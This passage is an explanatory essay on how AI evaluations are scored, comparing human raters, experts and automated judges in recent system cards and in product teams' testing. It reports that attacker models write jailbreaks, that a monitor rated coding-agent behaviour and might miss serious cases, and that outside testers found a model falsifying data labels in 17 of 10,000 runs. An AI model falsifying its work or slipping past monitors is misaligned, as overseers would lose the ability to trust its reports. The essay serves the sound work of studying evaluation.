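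An evaluator can check for this by having raters judge replies whose errors are already known, some with the assistant and some without it. The set should include plenty of correct replies, because if every reply contained an error, the test would reward an assistant that always objects.

### When the model knows more than the rater

All these remedies assume that someone can eventually recognise the right answer. That assumption fails when the model knows more than any rater the developer can hire. Suppose a model answers difficult yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, the best available experts are right 85% of the time, and the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. When an expert and the model disagree, the model is right 77% of the time, so most of the answers the expert marks as wrong are correct.

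The experts would agree with this model 81.5% of the time. They would agree 78% of the time with a weaker model that is right 90% of the time. The better model still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 5 points in accuracy to 3.5 points in agreement. A third model that always gives the answer the expert already believes would score 100%, although it is right only 85% of the time. Training on these ratings would make a model more likely to repeat the experts' mistakes.

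Asking several experts helps if their mistakes are independent. If three experts are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But experts in a field have often read the same textbooks, and a majority vote won't correct a mistake they all learned from those books.

Researchers can study this problem by using questions with known answers and giving raters less information than the model has. The debate experiments did this by not letting the judge read the whole story. This is a reasonable stand-in for a rater who lacks a fact that someone can quote, but a less convincing one for a rater who couldn't follow the argument even with the whole source.

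Sometimes a developer can avoid relying on the rater's knowledge by testing the answer. An engineer, for example, can test a design without understanding how the model found it. Other answers take longer to check. If a model recommends one of two research plans for reasons the experts can't assess, they may have to carry out both plans to learn whether the recommendation was right.

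## How much testing is still done by hand?

The largest developers now seem to use programs and other models for most of the scoring in their published tests. Human judges are slow, expensive and often wrong, but people still supply many of the test cases, look for faults that nobody has described yet, and judge work that only an expert can assess. Teams that build products on another company's model seem to rely on people much more, although the best evidence about them comes from early 2025.

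Whether people are the main check on a model depends on whether one counts the volume of checking or its influence on decisions. If a program scores 100,000 replies while an employee spends an afternoon with the model, nearly all the checking by volume is automatic. But if the employee notices a problem that delays the launch, the afternoon had more influence than the scores. Public documents contain a fair amount of information about volume and much less about influence.

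### What scores the tests in recent system cards

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. (These two are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and is only for vetted users.) The main tests include:

| Model | Test | Where the cases come from | What scores the result |
|---|---|---|---|
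| Astra | Harmful requests | Difficult conversations with real users | Not stated |
| Astra | Attempts to get past refusals | Attacker models | Not stated |
| Astra | Long conversations about mental health | Models playing users | Not stated |
| Astra | Factual errors | Conversations in which users reported a mistake | Not stated |
| Astra | Health questions | Conversations with rubrics by physicians | A model |
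| Astra | Behavior as a coding agent | Past tasks from OpenAI's staff | A model |
| Mythos 5.1 | Help with chemical and biological weapons | Experts working with the model | The same experts |
| Mythos 5.1 | Planning a defence against a crop disease | Teams of people using the model | Independent experts |
| Mythos 5.1 | Virology questions and tasks | Outside specialists | Automatic |
| Mythos 5.1 | General behavior | Simulated scenarios | Automatic |

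OpenAI doesn't report that people scored the replies in any of the six Astra tests. For tests whose scorer is "not stated", it gives only a rate, such as the share of replies that complied with its safety policies. A model probably scored these replies, since OpenAI repeats the tests on several models to compare them.

People did more to supply the test cases. OpenAI built the test of harmful requests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and users found the factual errors.

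Attacker models now write many of the jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model past its refusals. OpenAI built one fixed set of these prompts by having attackers such as its own GPT-Red try to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which helps show whether Astra can resist attacks it wasn't trained on. Other attackers change their approach after each reply in a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of $n$ attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a model will pass a test of 100 attempts only 37% of the time. Measuring this for many scenarios takes thousands of conversations, far more than human red teamers could repeat for every version of a model.

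The replay of staff coding tasks is almost entirely automatic. One model imitated the outside tools, and a monitor rated the behavior of both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on each of 54,218 tasks. If a person needed five minutes for each rating, the 108,436 ratings would take about 9,000 hours, or four and a half years of full-time work. A model also checked how realistic the replays were, and it mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time.

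The monitor gave a rating of 3 or higher to 34 of Astra's results and 73 of Sol's. People could read all 107 in a week or two, but it's much harder to check what the monitor missed. Suppose it missed as many of Astra's serious cases as it caught. Someone who read 1,000 of Astra's remaining results at random would have a 47% chance of finding at least one missed case, and would have to read about 4,800 for a 95% chance.

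Automatic scores also need corrections that human ratings might not. On the health tests, a longer reply has more chances to meet the physicians' criteria, even if the extra length is useless to a patient. On the version for clinicians, OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores nineteen days after publishing the card because it had set up the test incorrectly.

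Outside testers also automate their work. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, had three days with the model. It ran Astra 10,000 times on one simulated task and found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of the runs. It then did 20,000 more runs with a prompt that explained the harm false labels would cause, and found no falsified labels. At a minute per run, a person would need 500 hours to read all 30,000. Someone who read only 100 of the first 10,000 would have had about a 16% chance of seeing any of the 17.

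### Where people still do the scoring

Anthropic uses human judges for some of its most serious safety questions. Experts worked through scenarios with Mythos 5.1 to test whether it could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biology experts' median rating was 2. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while another gave it 0. With so few experts, the result can depend considerably on who is asked.

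In a second exercise, five biologists with PhDs worked with people skilled in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from which group. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. However, the specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model hadn't mentioned.

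The same model looked better on automated tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. But the people who worked with it reported overoptimistic plans, calculations wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into later steps of their work.

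Anthropic doubts some of its automatic scores as well. One test checks whether a model can design DNA that evades screening by gene-synthesis companies. Its scoring can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that wouldn't. Anthropic plans to drop that test. It also called a result on covert influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the model's targets were simulated rather than human.

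Anthropic says it may skip the most laborious human tests for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, because they probably wouldn't change its assessment of the model. Its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists only automated biology results. On those tests, Opus 5 did about as well as the older Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in biology.

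The human exercises for Anthropic's most capable models seem to be getting larger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which covers two scenarios with 16 participants each. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

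The participants' statements are weaker evidence than the grades. In METR's first trial, programmers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. A group attempting the same task without the model would provide a better comparison, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have used one here.

People score few of the tests, but their findings can matter a great deal. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace world-leading specialists because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgment was poor, and it made mistakes that only experts would catch. These reasons are much closer to the experts' comments than to any benchmark score.

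Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's assessments of borderline risks as "a function of vibes". In his view, the company collects many numbers and then decides whether they amount to a new level of risk, without making clear how high a number would have changed its decision. He agrees with most of the decisions. His description is a little unfair, since Anthropic publishes cut-offs for several individual tests, but none of them determines the overall decision by itself.

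### Testing that system cards leave out

System cards mostly cover safety and capabilities, so they are a poor guide to how much people test a product's tone or ease of use. Even daily testing by hundreds of people might not appear in one. Companies often publish no score from staff spot checks like those OpenAI described in 2025.

Anthropic's July and September cards both mention its paid raters and red teamers, but neither passage gives the number of workers or judgments. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate what share of Anthropic's testing is done by people, whether in hours, money or replies.

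Launch announcements contain some of the missing human judgments. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers thought the new models communicated more clearly than earlier ones. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), an early tester had several Claude models build a game from a single prompt, and Opus 5.5 scored highest because of its graphics and polish. According to the same announcement, however, the company's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios.

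The contents of a card can also change within weeks. The July card for Opus 5 and the September card for Fable 5.1 both have a section on pilot use, but only the July section includes informal reports. Anthropic may still have been collecting them in September.

### Teams that build on other companies' models

Many companies that put a language model into a product didn't train it themselves. They have to test the whole product, including the prompts, the search system that finds documents for the model, and the user interface. Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who do this kind of work, in fields from health care to car voice systems.

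Seventeen of the interviewees collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts, 13 used automated tests and 12 did vibe checks. Only three used LLM judges. These counts show only how many interviewees described each method, so they can't establish that humans did most of the testing. The interviewees didn't consider automated tests reliable enough. None ran a large general benchmark on their product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless".

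Some of the informal checks were quite systematic. A designer working on a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud to hear whether they sounded like a real person, and entered marks in a huge spreadsheet. A data scientist who builds tools for the police first tried prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generated many more replies with different models and settings for users to rate.

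Watching users can also correct developers' idea of what counts as a fault. In one test, a voice assistant did something only loosely related to the user's request. The engineers thought it was a bug, but the user was delighted and thought it had done exactly what they wanted. A thumbs-up would have recorded the user's pleasure, but not that the engineers had expected something different. For an interviewee who works on legal research, a thumbs-down couldn't show which of several possible errors the lawyer had found.

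Van der Maden and colleagues cite the team behind Google's NotebookLM, which wanted to know whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining. Neither yes-or-no ratings nor numerical scales worked well, because whether a joke is funny depends heavily on its context.

A larger study at Microsoft, by Nahar and colleagues, combined 26 interviews with 332 survey responses. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise it as finding that teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing. That figure may actually be a share of respondents, because a survey can seldom measure effort so precisely and the study's other figures look like shares of respondents or teams, with 36.3% having proper evaluation mechanisms and 46.5% reporting that they chose metrics ad hoc. If so, it may show only how many used manual testing, which could include a team that reads 20 replies before each release and runs 5,000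 automatic tests every night.

People trusted manual checks before chat assistants existed. In a 2022 study of computer-generated text, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues drew on 18 interviews and 61 survey responses and found that 71% trusted manual inspection more than automated methods. Most participants were academics, and 77% evaluated systems mainly to report results in papers, so the figure is weak evidence of how companies decide what to release.

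Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to systems that behave unpredictably, and that researchers should help teams do them better instead of trying to replace them. Earlier researchers tended to treat manual testing as a temporary phase that would end when better metrics arrived. Van der Maden and colleagues also point out that a team often can't tell from a poor score what to fix, since the cause could be the prompt, the search system or the model. Reading the failed replies may at least give the team a clue.

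The argument is convincing for a first look at a new model or product, because a team can't write a test for a fault it hasn't imagined. It is weaker for later releases, when the team already knows many of the faults it wants to avoid. Eleven of the interviewees were trying to turn their informal methods into reusable tests, and one described the team's current practice as "not at all scientific". Some of them may have been testing by hand only because they lacked the time or tools for anything else, and it is hard to tell from interviews whether that was the reason or whether the work required it.

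OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more time and better tools than smaller companies, have automated much of the repetitive testing but still depend on users, staff and experts to discover new kinds of fault. Smaller companies will probably automate more of their testing too as LLM judges become cheaper and easier to set up. Three in 19 teams used LLM judges in early 2025, and the share is probably already well above that.
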